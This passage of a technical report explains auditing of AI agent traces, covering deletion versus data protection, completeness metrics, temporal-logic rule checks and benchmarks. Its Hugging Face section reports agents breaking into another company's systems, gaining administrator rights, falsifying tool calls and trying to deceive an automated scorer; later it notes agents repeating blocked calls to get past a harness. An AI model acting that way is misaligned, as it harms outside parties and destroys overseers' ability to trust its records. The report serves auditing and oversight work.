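All of these methods make records hard to delete, which can conflict with data protection. The insurer's trace contains the claimant's bank account and perhaps a medical report. An auditor may want these for years, beyond the AI Act's minimum periods, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. If the insurer deletes entry 2 to protect the claimant, the chain breaks just as it would if the insurer were hiding something.

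A common answer is to keep only fingerprints of the text in the protected log. Sharif's draft format, Halo-record and Agent Flight Recorder all do some version of this. The chain then stays intact when the insurer deletes the text, but the auditor still loses its contents.

A fingerprint can also reveal the text it was computed from. There are only a million possible sums between 0.01 and 10,000 euros, so anyone with a laptop could compute the fingerprint of every one within seconds and look for the one in the log. A date of birth would take even less time. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before it computes the fingerprint, and by deleting that value together with the text.

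Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the text and gives each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive just those three keys. To erase an event permanently, the operator has to destroy its key, but the recorder derives that key from a key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the event's key is useless while the batch key exists. The batch key is derived from a master key, so deleting the batch key seems to be useless too while the master key exists. To erase one claimant's data and keep the other events in the batch readable, the operator would have to re-encrypt those events under new keys.

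Even then, the time and the name of the tool stay readable in the log, and someone with access to the bank's ledger could match them to a payment. The fingerprint is computed from the unencrypted text, so anyone who guessed every field of the event exactly could still confirm the guess. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone can link the remaining data to a person, and the company's retention rules.

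Removing personal data before it reaches the log avoids some of these problems but isn't reliable. Halo-record searches for patterns typical of passwords and personal data, so it could recognise an account number but probably not a sentence about a claimant's illness. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend recording who reads the log, and they warn that audit logs must not become a pretext for watching employees. The insurer's trace records how each claims handler and manager works, whether or not anyone intended that.

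Fingerprints therefore let an outsider check that a record is unaltered without reading it. The insurer still has to decide who may read the text and for how long.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed show how much people can reconstruct from a record that has far too many entries to read and is missing others.

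Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an openly available model on its own machines and obtained a timeline and a list of the credentials involved. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company still didn't know which model was behind the activity and hadn't finished checking whether the incident affected customers' data.

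*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures from a later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face took these actions from logs in an online workspace that the agents had used and matched them with its own logs. Kuan told Zorz that, according to Hugging Face's write-up, the company retrieved only part of the agents' logs. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so a log of only successful calls would have left out most of what the agents did.

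For several days, Hugging Face had a record of the actions but didn't know whose agents had taken them, and OpenAI didn't realize that its own agents' transcripts belonged to the incident Hugging Face had announced. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The delegation records that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose probably wouldn't have helped, because the proposal assumes that the receiving service expects the agent and cooperates.

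The most detailed account of the evidence from OpenAI's side is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

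| Question | What METR established | What remained open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Whether the data left out a few agents |
| When did each action happen? | Approximate times, checked against 20 exact ones from OpenAI | The exact times of the other actions |
| How complete is the data? | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | What the missing parts contained, and some messages sent by other routes |
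| Do the transcripts show what ran? | Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests | Whether subtler falsifications exist |
| Did agents alter records later? | No successful case found | METR couldn't rule it out |

The falsified tool calls matter most for auditing. For these calls, the transcript showed one command, but a different one had run. A hash chain would not have revealed this, because the entries were false from the start. An independent record on the receiving side, such as Hugging Face's own log, is better evidence in such cases.

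OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. If a witness outside that system had stored the number of messages and the latest fingerprint on 13 July, METR could have checked whether anything from the period it was investigating had changed since. Without that record, METR could only say that it thought a significant alteration unlikely.

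Hugging Face and METR also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the solutions to the test they were taking, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR could read the agents' chains of thought and Hugging Face had only recorded actions, so METR's view is probably better informed. But it rests partly on self-reports from agents that had been looking for ways to deceive a scorer they believed would read their transcripts.

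The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that METR sometimes noticed only much later. Their search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, so the true share is probably above 7%. For a time the investigators also mistook a recurring word, which was part of an agent's name, for the name of a project phase. A register of the agents' identities would have prevented that mistake.

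The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI selected the data and could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more, expanding the collection from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300. METR then substantially revised its findings.

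### When only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no log. If someone copies the fraud-check agent's report into an email, the trace doesn't go with it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such cases, implicit execution tracing, which puts a hidden mark in the wording itself.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. In this method every agent has a secret key that makes some candidates slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that changes with the preceding tokens. Readers shouldn't notice, but an auditor who has all the keys can calculate how well each token fits each agent's pattern. A single token says little, so the auditor averages over a window of $w$ tokens:

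$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

Here $x_j(a)$ is the fit between token $j$ and agent $a$. The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch, and a lasting change in the averages suggests that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that had to guess from the text alone which agent wrote what got less than a third right. Older marking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74.4% to 84.2%, so the new method improved on them, but sometimes only slightly. The marks had no clear effect on the accuracy of a small model's answers to arithmetic and school mathematics questions.

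Finding the agent that caused a failure is a different and harder task. Nian and colleagues took records of failed runs, removed the agents' names and asked a language model which agent was responsible. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden marks, depending on how it went through the record, and in at most 4.2% without them. Even with all the names in place, the best result was about 54%. These results are too unreliable for an insurer to use to blame an agent or the company that supplied it.

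The method also requires every agent to apply its mark honestly, and it doesn't deal with an agent that omits its mark or forges another's. Thorough rewriting gradually destroys the marks. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on marking agents' actions instead of their words, notes that marks in text are also largely lost when an agent's decision becomes a structured tool call. Hidden marks might show that the fraud-check agent wrote the false sentence about the bank account, but they couldn't identify the agent behind the payment in event 8. A payment call contains little more than a sum and an account number, and changing either to carry a mark would send the wrong amount or pay the wrong person.

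## Measuring how complete a trace is

Well before a log is lost and an investigator needs hidden marks, the insurer would want to know how much its traces leave out. To measure this, Nian and colleagues define seven metrics in *Auditable Agents* that express the five parts of an audit verdict as numbers. Most are simple fractions, but they are hard to calculate because the denominator is usually the number of events that really happened, and an auditor usually has only the number that the harness recorded.

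### Seven metrics for one payment

Suppose the insurer's log omits the blocked attempt in event 6 and the manager's approval in event 7 but records the other six events.

The action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps about which the record preserves anything at all:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s_i \in S_{\mathrm{rel}} : \hat F(s_i) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

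The organisation has to specify $S_{\mathrm{rel}}$, the set of steps that matter for an audit. $\hat F(s_i)$ is the set of fields about step $s_i$ that an auditor can recover from all the entries together.

An entry that gives only the name of the payment tool counts in full here. Record fidelity makes up for that by measuring how much survives about each covered step:

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|}\sum_{s_i \in S_{\mathrm{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i) \cap \hat F(s_i)|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)|}$$

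$S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the set of covered steps, and $F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_i)$ is the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct what step $s_i$ did. If each of the six entries needs five fields (say time, actor, action, arguments and result) and 24 of the 30 are present, fidelity is 0.80.

The other five metrics are easier to put in words:

| Metric | Definition | Claims example |
| --- | --- | --- |
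| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | 4 of 6, or 0.67 |
| Gap burden (GB) | Total size of the phases that the record doesn't show | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | 2 of 3, or 0.67 |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Share of relevant steps whose whole delegation chain the auditor can recover | 5 of 8, or 0.63 |
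| Integrity strength (IS) | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for a hash chain, 3 for signatures | 3, if the harness signs its entries |

The six phases are the request, the gathering of information (events 2 and 3), the fraud check (events 4 and 5), the blocked attempt, the approval and the payment. Gap burden can count steps or time, and Nian and colleagues require an organisation to pick one unit and keep to it. If, for example, the manager took three hours to approve and the rest of the run took two minutes, the log is missing a quarter of the steps but nearly all of the time.

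The attribution figure assumes that the entry for event 5 names only the fraud-check agent. The integrity scale's highest level is signatures, so it has no level for an outside witness.

The insurer's three rules require a manager's approval, a fraud check, and a query of the policy database before this payment. As long as the six lost fields include no times or actions, the log shows whether the fraud check and the query came before the payment, but not whether a manager approved it first.

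An auditor can't tell from this log whether anyone approved the 2,400 euros, even though the log has coverage of 0.75, fidelity of 0.80 and two thirds of the rules decidable. The rule that can't be decided is the one the insurer wrote to stop large payments from leaving without approval.

### How one missing field spreads

The proposition about undecidable rules explains why a small omission can do this much damage. A rule $\pi$ needs a set of fields $F_\pi$, and only certain steps $S_\pi$ could supply them. An auditor can decide the rule only if

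$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \hat F(s_i)$$

A field that is missing from every step in $S_\pi$ breaks the inclusion, and that is the whole proof.

In the claims example, one lost entry made one rule undecidable in one run. The damage is much larger when the log's format has no field for information the rules need. If the harness never stores who approved an action, every rule about approvals becomes undecidable in every run, including those for payments, address changes and exports of customer data. If 15 of the insurer's 40 rules needed the approver's identity, the decidable share could never exceed 25 of 40, or 0.63, however many entries the log held.

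Draft standards can have such gaps too. Zhao (2026) continues the same framework in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and identifies a gap in AIMS, an IETF working-group draft on authorising agents. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could not show whether an agent had emailed a forbidden address.

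### A pass mark for auditability

Nian and colleagues combine the metrics by giving each its own threshold. A run is auditable, for a given set of rules, if

$$\mathrm{ACR} \ge \tau_1,\;\; \mathrm{RF} \ge \tau_2,\;\; \mathrm{LPC} \ge \tau_3,\;\; \mathrm{GB} \le \tau_4,\;\; \mathrm{SPDR} \ge \tau_5,\;\; \mathrm{AC} \ge \tau_6,\;\; \mathrm{IS} \ge \tau_7$$

This is better than adding the metrics up, because signatures on every entry can't make up for a missing delegation chain. But most of the metrics are still averages. With a threshold of 0.65 for decidable rules and similarly lenient thresholds for the other metrics, the claims run would count as auditable. The insurer could also raise the share of decidable rules to 9 of 10 by adding seven rules that can be checked from a tool's name alone. An organisation with no rules scores 1 by definition, since it has no undecidable rules. A safer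 test would list the rules that must be decidable in every run and apply the share only to the rest.

Logging more events can lower fidelity. Suppose the harness starts to log blocked attempts but stores only the action. The new entry for event 6 has one of five fields, so coverage rises to 0.88 while fidelity falls to 0.71. With a fidelity threshold of 0.75, the run would now fail because the insurer had recorded more. A training reward based on fidelity alone would create the same incentive to log less. Nian and colleagues correctly note that improving any metric can never turn an auditable run into an unauditable one, but adding to the log can make a metric worse.

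They give no guidance on setting the thresholds, which they say probably depend on the risks, laws and rules of each deployment.

### The unknown total

The total is known because the example is invented. An auditor with only the log would see six entries and calculate coverage of six out of six.

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. Zhao cites ISA 315, an international auditing standard that separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event). Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, and hash chains and signatures don't establish either.

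*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its records are complete by construction and that links between them show an auditor exactly which ones are missing. The links would help, because if the entry for the payment refers to an approval entry that isn't in the log, the auditor knows what to look for. But a link can lead only to an event that the recorder detected, so the claim holds only if every action passes through the architecture, which an auditor would want to check.

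Missing records don't affect all findings equally. For example, an auditor might check the claim that every payment above 1,000 euros in March had prior approval. Under Zhao's decision rule, a single authenticated payment above that amount in March without prior approval contradicts the claim, however much of the log is missing. To support the claim, the insurer would need evidence that the log captured every such payment and that each one had prior approval. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

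### Absent events and absent records

If a log lacks event 7, either nobody approved the payment, which breaks the rule, or the manager approved it and the harness didn't record the approval.

Zhao illustrates the difference with two emails from an invented firm, where a person must authorise certain emails before the agent sends them. The agent's own log contains no authorisation for either email. For the first, the authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no authorisation either, so the email broke the rule. For the second, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, so the verdict is undecidable. An auditor can treat the absence of an event from a record as evidence only if the record that should contain it is complete.

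Lifecycle coverage doesn't solve this, because its denominator contains only phases that occurred. Nian and colleagues suggest that harnesses may need to mark the start and end of each phase, and they call this an open measurement problem. At the insurer, the harness could write one entry when it asks for approval and another when it stops waiting. A start without an end would indicate a lost or unfinished phase. An entry recording that the harness had asked for no approval would be even more useful. If the log contained no marker, though, both explanations would remain possible.

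### What counts as one event

Even an auditor who has seen everything the agent did must choose a unit for measuring coverage. Suppose the claims agent writes a short script that changes forty claim files, and the harness logs the script as one tool call. Coverage is one of one if the auditor counts tool calls, but it could be zero of forty if the auditor counts changed files. The count of files could also be forty of forty, because one entry can cover several steps and the script's text may identify every file.

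Nian and colleagues list tool calls, file operations and database queries as relevant actions, but their definition doesn't specify whether to count a script that performs forty file operations as one tool call, as forty file operations, or as both. Two companies could therefore report a coverage of 0.95 and mean quite different things by it.

For most audits, the better unit is probably the effect, such as a payment, a changed record or a sent message. Rules usually concern effects, and outside systems count them too. But a blocked attempt has no effect, so the insurer would have to count refusals separately.

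### Test environments with a known total

The designers of a test environment know what a trace should contain because they decided it beforehand. For each of its simulated household robot scenarios, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists the links, called "audit edges", that the trace must contain, such as the one between an action and the decision that permitted it. The audit completeness score compares the trace with that list.

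In the worked example, a robot has to fetch a mug it can't see, and may open a cabinet of fragile items only with a supervisor's approval. One robot opens the cabinet without approval and completes the task, but gets an audit completeness score of 0.6 because its trace lacks the decision on whether it was allowed to open the cabinet. Another asks first, waits 1.2 seconds for approval, and also completes the task, with a score of 1.0.

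Qin and colleagues give no formula for the score. If every link counted equally, one missing link couldn't produce a score of 0.6, so either the links have different weights or the trace lacked more than one.

The experiment raises further doubts. In its 25 scenarios about unauthorised actions, the simulated robot planner to which the researchers had added a trace logger scored 1.0, and the other three planners scored 0. The result therefore separates systems that log such decisions from systems that don't, but it doesn't show how the score behaves for partial logs, which are what a real company would have. One of the planners that scored 0 was built only for task success, yet the planner of that kind in the worked example scored 0.6.

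Qin and colleagues included a dilemma in about a fifth of the scenarios in each group, and one of the three kinds of dilemma was a deliberately incomplete trace. The planner with the logger still averaged 1.000 over the 25 scenarios, so either none of them had such a trace or the score did not reflect the gap.

The overall results show again that an average can hide a total failure. One planner with an audit completeness of 0 in those scenarios still had an overall governance score of 0.72 out of 1, mostly because it rarely chose restricted actions and recovered well from faults. Qin and colleagues recommend reading each dimension separately for this reason. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that their scores predict anything about robots in real use.

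### Reporting what the evidence can't resolve

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), which gives no completeness score, describes a synthetic workplace where an agent books clinic appointments or approves insurance claims, and a value changes after the agent has seen it. In the insurance task, the reimbursement limit changes while the agent is filling in the form. The researchers had to establish whether a wrong payment was the agent's fault or happened because the change had misfired or the new limit had never reached the agent.

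One approach keeps separate records of the application serving a page and of the harness delivering an observation to the model. Neither record shows that the model understood the observation. Before any run, each check of the environment returns a pass, a violation or a monitor error, and a check that can't run never counts as a pass. After the run, separate code recomputes the result from the archived evidence. If the archive doesn't contain enough evidence to settle a point, that point stays unresolved.

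For the clinic bookings, the separate code agreed with the original verdict in all 51 counted runs. But Kadu and colleagues state that this excludes one requirement, that the appointment fit the user's calendar. The archive can show that the slot was free but not that it fit the calendar, so they infer the fit from how they generated the tasks. For the insurance claims, the archive was sufficient for all four requirements. A statement that the archive covers everything except the calendar is more useful to an auditor than a score of 0.8, because it identifies the missing evidence and the conclusions that depend on it.

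Kadu and colleagues also deliberately damaged archived runs to test their checks. In the most demanding test, an AI agent from another company received the rules, the data format and some archives, then designed the damage and wrote the program to apply it. The checks caught 25 of 39 damaged archives, accepted 12 as clean, and wrongly rejected three of 16 sound archives. Simple log checks caught only four of the 39. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected answers but kept the original count.

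Kadu and colleagues tested completeness more directly by making 19 damaged insurance archives. The checks rejected 16, but one of the three they accepted was a run whose record had been cut short. So a truncated trace could enter the results unnoticed even in an environment designed for auditing, with carefully written checks.

A company can also plant events in a live system. The insurer could have its agent make 100 small payments to one of the insurer's own accounts, then look for them in the trace. If all 100 are there, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the harness loses fewer than 3% of such payments. This estimate holds only if real payments take the same route as the planted ones. The test would not detect missing records of a nightly script that bypasses the checkpoint, or of a kind of event that nobody thought to plant.

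### Counting from outside

For real events, the best remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes. Zhao requires that every relevant action reach this record and that the auditor check the record and the trace against each other. A payment that appears only in the bank's ledger is an omission from the trace, while one that appears only in the trace either failed or never took place.

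Each outside record covers only some of the insurer's events:

| Entry missing from the trace | Outside record that could reveal the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Event 5, call to the fraud service | The service's own log or its invoices |
| Event 6, blocked payment | A log of the model's requests and replies, kept outside the harness |
| Event 7, manager's approval | The approval system's log |
| Event 8, payment | The bank's ledger |

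The bank's ledger, the most obvious choice, would not reveal either gap in the worked example. It would confirm the one payment that went out, but would not show the attempt that the harness blocked or the approval that followed.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes the kind of record needed for event 6. A harness has to call the model, so a separate process can log every request and reply in a ledger that the harness doesn't control. Comparing the ledger with the harness's trace reveals omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and fabrications or rewrites, which appear only in the trace. At the insurer, the ledger would show two requests to pay 2,400 euros where the trace had only one.

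The comparison has to be automatic, because *Hearsay* found that giving a reader the ledger did not improve the reader's answers. Most of what examiners cited from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger shows that the model wrote those words, not that they were true. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits it into comparable units, and a list of exceptions for text that the harness may write itself. Someone therefore still has to decide what counts as one event, but they have to do so explicitly. The ledger also can't show whether a requested payment went through, or reveal any payment made without a model.

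Matching can fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a shared account. If the claims agent and the nightly script use the same account, and the bank reports nine payments where the trace has eight, the script may have made the ninth. In a worksheet for the email case, Zhao recommends putting a shared identifier on every message and having the mail gateway record which program sent it. Zhao concedes that even then, no comparison can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

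### The cost of logging everything

An insurer worried about gaps might record every file operation, model input and screen, but a fuller log contains more personal data and gives an auditor more material to get through. Storage is a lesser problem, though it can still matter. Kadu and colleagues, for example, left the screenshots out of their published archive because of their size.

Nian and colleagues propose starting from the rules and recording only the fields those rules need. They also suggest redaction, encryption and fingerprints, but say they haven't established which of these leave enough detail for an audit. A log designed around today's rules may also lack fields that future rules need. If the insurer adopts such a rule next year, it can't apply it to old runs, because later analysis can't recover data that wasn't recorded. Likewise, a signature added to an old log protects it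 only from that day on.

Payments, refusals, approvals and hand-offs are few and often disputed, so the insurer could reasonably record them in full. It could record less about file reads, but this would lower its coverage figure, and it would have to explain why.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Nian and colleagues don report no values for their seven metrics on any deployed system. Their nearest substitute for field evidence is a code scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They argue that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that the findings don't measure auditability directly. The scanner's raw counts may also include many false alarms. A newer version produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615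 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately grants its extensions wide privileges.

The other evidence comes from constructed settings. Qin and colleagues tested simulated robots, Kadu and colleagues tested a synthetic workplace, and Zhao wrote the email records for teaching without running an agent. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the Hugging Face case. That estimate comes from a real incident, but it covers only one channel and doesn't measure how many fields survived or for which rules an auditor could determine compliance.

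A company could calculate at least one of these figures now. If the agent has its own account, the insurer could take last month's agent payments from the bank's ledger and count how many have an entry in the trace. Dividing that count by the number of payments in the ledger would give it a coverage rate, but only for payments.

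## Checking a trace against an organisation's rules

A payment recorded in the trace may still have broken the insurer's rules. To find out, someone has to turn each rule into a test. "Payments above 1,000 euros need prior human approval" is clear enough for a claims handler, but a program needs definitions of "prior" and of which entries count as payments and approvals.

### From a sentence to a formula

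Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez based their rule language, AgentLTL, on it. A trace in AgentLTL is a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. The manager's approval in event 7 therefore has to be on the list as a call too, for example to the approval system. A formula is either true or false for a given trace. The main operators are:

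- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$: the same, except that $\psi$ may never hold, in which case $\varphi$ has to hold throughout.

The approval rule needs the last operator, "weak until":

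$$\neg\,\mathrm{pay}_{>1000}\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\mathrm{approve}$$

The formula means that no payment above 1,000 euros goes out until someone has approved it, and that if nobody approves, no such payment ever goes out. With $\mathsf{U}$ in place of $\mathsf{W}$, the formula would be false for every run without an approval, even one with no payments.

The insurer has to define "pay" and "approve" itself. "Pay" should match only payments that went through. Otherwise, the attempt in event 6 would break the rule even though the harness blocked it. "Approve" should match only an approval by someone authorised to give it. With these definitions, the formula is true for the insurer's trace, because no payment goes out in the first six events and the manager approves in event 7.

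Unfortunately, it would also be true if the agent paid 50,000 euros to somebody else in event 9, since one approval satisfies the formula for the rest of the run. AgentLTL can apply a formula separately to each item it finds in a trace, which solves this:

$$\forall x \in D(\tau):\;\; \neg\,\mathrm{pay}(x)\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\mathrm{approve}(x)$$

$D(\tau)$ is the list of payments above 1,000 euros in the trace $\tau$, and $x$ is one of them, identified by its claim, payee and sum. Each payment now needs its own approval. The agent could still pay the approved 2,400 euros twice, so the insurer would need a second formula that limits each approval to one payment. The agent could also split the sum into three payments of 800 euros, none of which would be on the list. To catch that, the formula would have to add up the payments on a claim, and it is unclear from the original sentence whether it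 should.

AgentLTL's ready-made Before condition does not suit this rule, because it compares only the first call of each kind and is false if either call is missing. With it, the insurer would miss an unapproved payment later in the run and get a false alarm whenever a run ended without a payment.

The formula returns only "kept" or "violated", even when the trace lacks the information to decide. If the harness failed to log the approval, the result would be a violation. If the harness dropped the amount, a search for payments above 1,000 euros could find nothing, and the result would be that the agent had kept the rule. The insurer has to check for missing fields before it trusts either result.

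### One score for a run

AgentLTL combines the results for all the rules into a compliance score. If there are $n$ rules, rule $i$ has the weight $w_i$, and $B$ is the set of broken rules, the score is one minus the broken rules' share of the total weight:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Suppose the insurer gives the approval rule a weight of 3 and the rules that require a fraud check and a query of the policy database a weight of 1 each. A run that breaks only the approval rule scores $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. A run that skips both the fraud check and the query scores 0.6.

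People have to choose the weights, because the logic doesn't determine them. The score also depends on how many rules are in the set. If the insurer added five rules about exporting customer data, each with a weight of 1, a run that exported nothing would automatically keep all five. The run with the unapproved payment would then score 0.7 instead of 0.4. AgentLTL also reports the result for each rule, and an auditor should read those results before the score.

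### Before the call or after the run

A harness can also use the formulas to stop a call. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. If none could, it blocks the call. This works for the approval rule, because approval given after a large payment has gone out doesn't satisfy it. The proposed payment has no result yet, so the harness has to treat it as if it had gone through.

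A program can judge a rule such as "tell the claimant the outcome" only after the run ends, because until then the agent might still comply. A deadline makes earlier detection possible. If the agent must refer a fraud warning to a person within five steps, the harness can detect the failure once the fifth step has passed, though by then there is no single bad call to block. Some rules can be partly enforced during the run. If the agent must query the policy database exactly once, the harness can block a second query, but it can detect a missing query only at the end.

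The insurer can sometimes rewrite a rule so that the harness can enforce it. For example, the rule "The agent may not close a claim until it has told the claimant the outcome" lets the harness refuse a premature call to close the claim. But it would not stop an agent from leaving the claim open and never telling the claimant the outcome.

### Seven models on AgentLTL's benchmark

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of workflow at five levels of difficulty. In one type, the agent calls a tool to get a list of numbers, passes the even ones to a second tool and the odd ones to a third, and has a fourth tool add up the results. The tools do fixed arithmetic and have uninformative names such as "tool_b", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A correct run takes between 2 and 50 calls. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings:

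- **No intervention:** the program scores the finished trace.
- **Block and warn:** the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, it goes through.
- **Stop:** the harness blocks such calls and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

The table gives average compliance and the share of correct final answers:

| Model | Compliance: no intervention | Block and warn | Stop | Correct: no intervention | Block and warn | Stop |
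| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
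| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly with a compliance of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered 43.3% correctly with a compliance of 0.874. A test of final answers alone would rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro higher, but anyone who cares mostly about procedure would prefer Qwen3-Next-80B.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, but this low score needs careful interpretation. A program had generated the rules from one correct run of each task, and the arithmetic tools have no memory, so many changes of order would not have changed the result. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often send several calls at once when they should make them one after another. That is harmless with these tools but would be serious at the insurer, where the agent might start the payment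 alongside the fraud check.

The scoring also counts some mistakes twice. Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers. One layer checks the order of the whole sequence of calls and another checks the order of pairs of calls, so a single misplaced call can break rules in both. The scoring gives the most weight to the order and number of calls, because one early arithmetic error would break every later check on exact values.

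Blocking with a warning raised compliance in five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez's figures show fewer correct answers in five of the seven, although they conclude that blocking improved accuracy for most models. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez do not offer a general explanation of when intervention helps.

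Stopping the run did worse. The paper calls it the worst setting for four of the seven models, but its tables show that it had the lowest compliance for three models and the fewest correct answers for five. The scoring partly explains this, because a run that ends early is counted as breaking every rule about steps it never reached.

The insurer couldn't use "block and warn" for the approval rule, since the agent could make an unapproved payment by repeating the blocked call. In the experiment, agents repeated the blocked call after about 2.4% of roughly 135,000 interventions. One weak model, Gemma-4-26B, caused around 70% of the interventions, so the low overall rate is poor evidence of how the others behave. AgentLTL also has a stricter level that halts the run at the first violation, which Elkoussy and Perez didn't test. Halting can also do damage, for example if the payment system has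 already reserved the money and the claim file still shows the claim as open.

### A record for rules that don't exist yet

The rule "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" has no obvious formula. The insurer could forbid messages that contain a date of birth or an account number, but a description of an unusual accident can identify someone just as well. AgentLTL cannot express a rule that similar claims should get similar treatment, because that rule compares different runs and an AgentLTL formula applies to only one trace at a time.

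For rules like the first, the usual alternative is to use a model as a judge. The model reads the trace and a plain-language version of the rule, then decides whether the agent followed it. Each time the insurer adopts a new rule, the model has to reread every stored trace.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method meant to avoid rereading the trace for each rule. A writer model reads each trace once, without knowing any rule, and produces a "ledger", a short factual account of what the agent did. The writer is instructed not to judge anything. Later, a reader model gets one rule and the ledger, but not the trace, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The ledger format that worked best was a chronological prose account of about 1,100 tokens that gave the recipient, amount and outcome of each action.

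Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on 900 traces from three existing benchmarks. SHADE-Arena contains office tasks in which the agent sometimes also carries out a hidden harmful task. τ-bench covers airline and shop customer service, and τ²-bench covers telephone support. Some rules name a tool and forbid a single action, such as cancelling a reservation. Others forbid the same action without naming the tool, and a third group depends on a combination of facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. A script worked out the correct verdicts from the tool results.

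The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that followed it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. "12B" and "31B" are model sizes in billions of parameters. The 12B model both wrote and read the ledger. The extraction script lists the tool calls with their addresses, amounts and other identifiers without using a model, and the 12B model then judges that list.

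| Traces and rules | 12B rereads trace | 31B rereads trace | 12B reads extracted list | 12B reads ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
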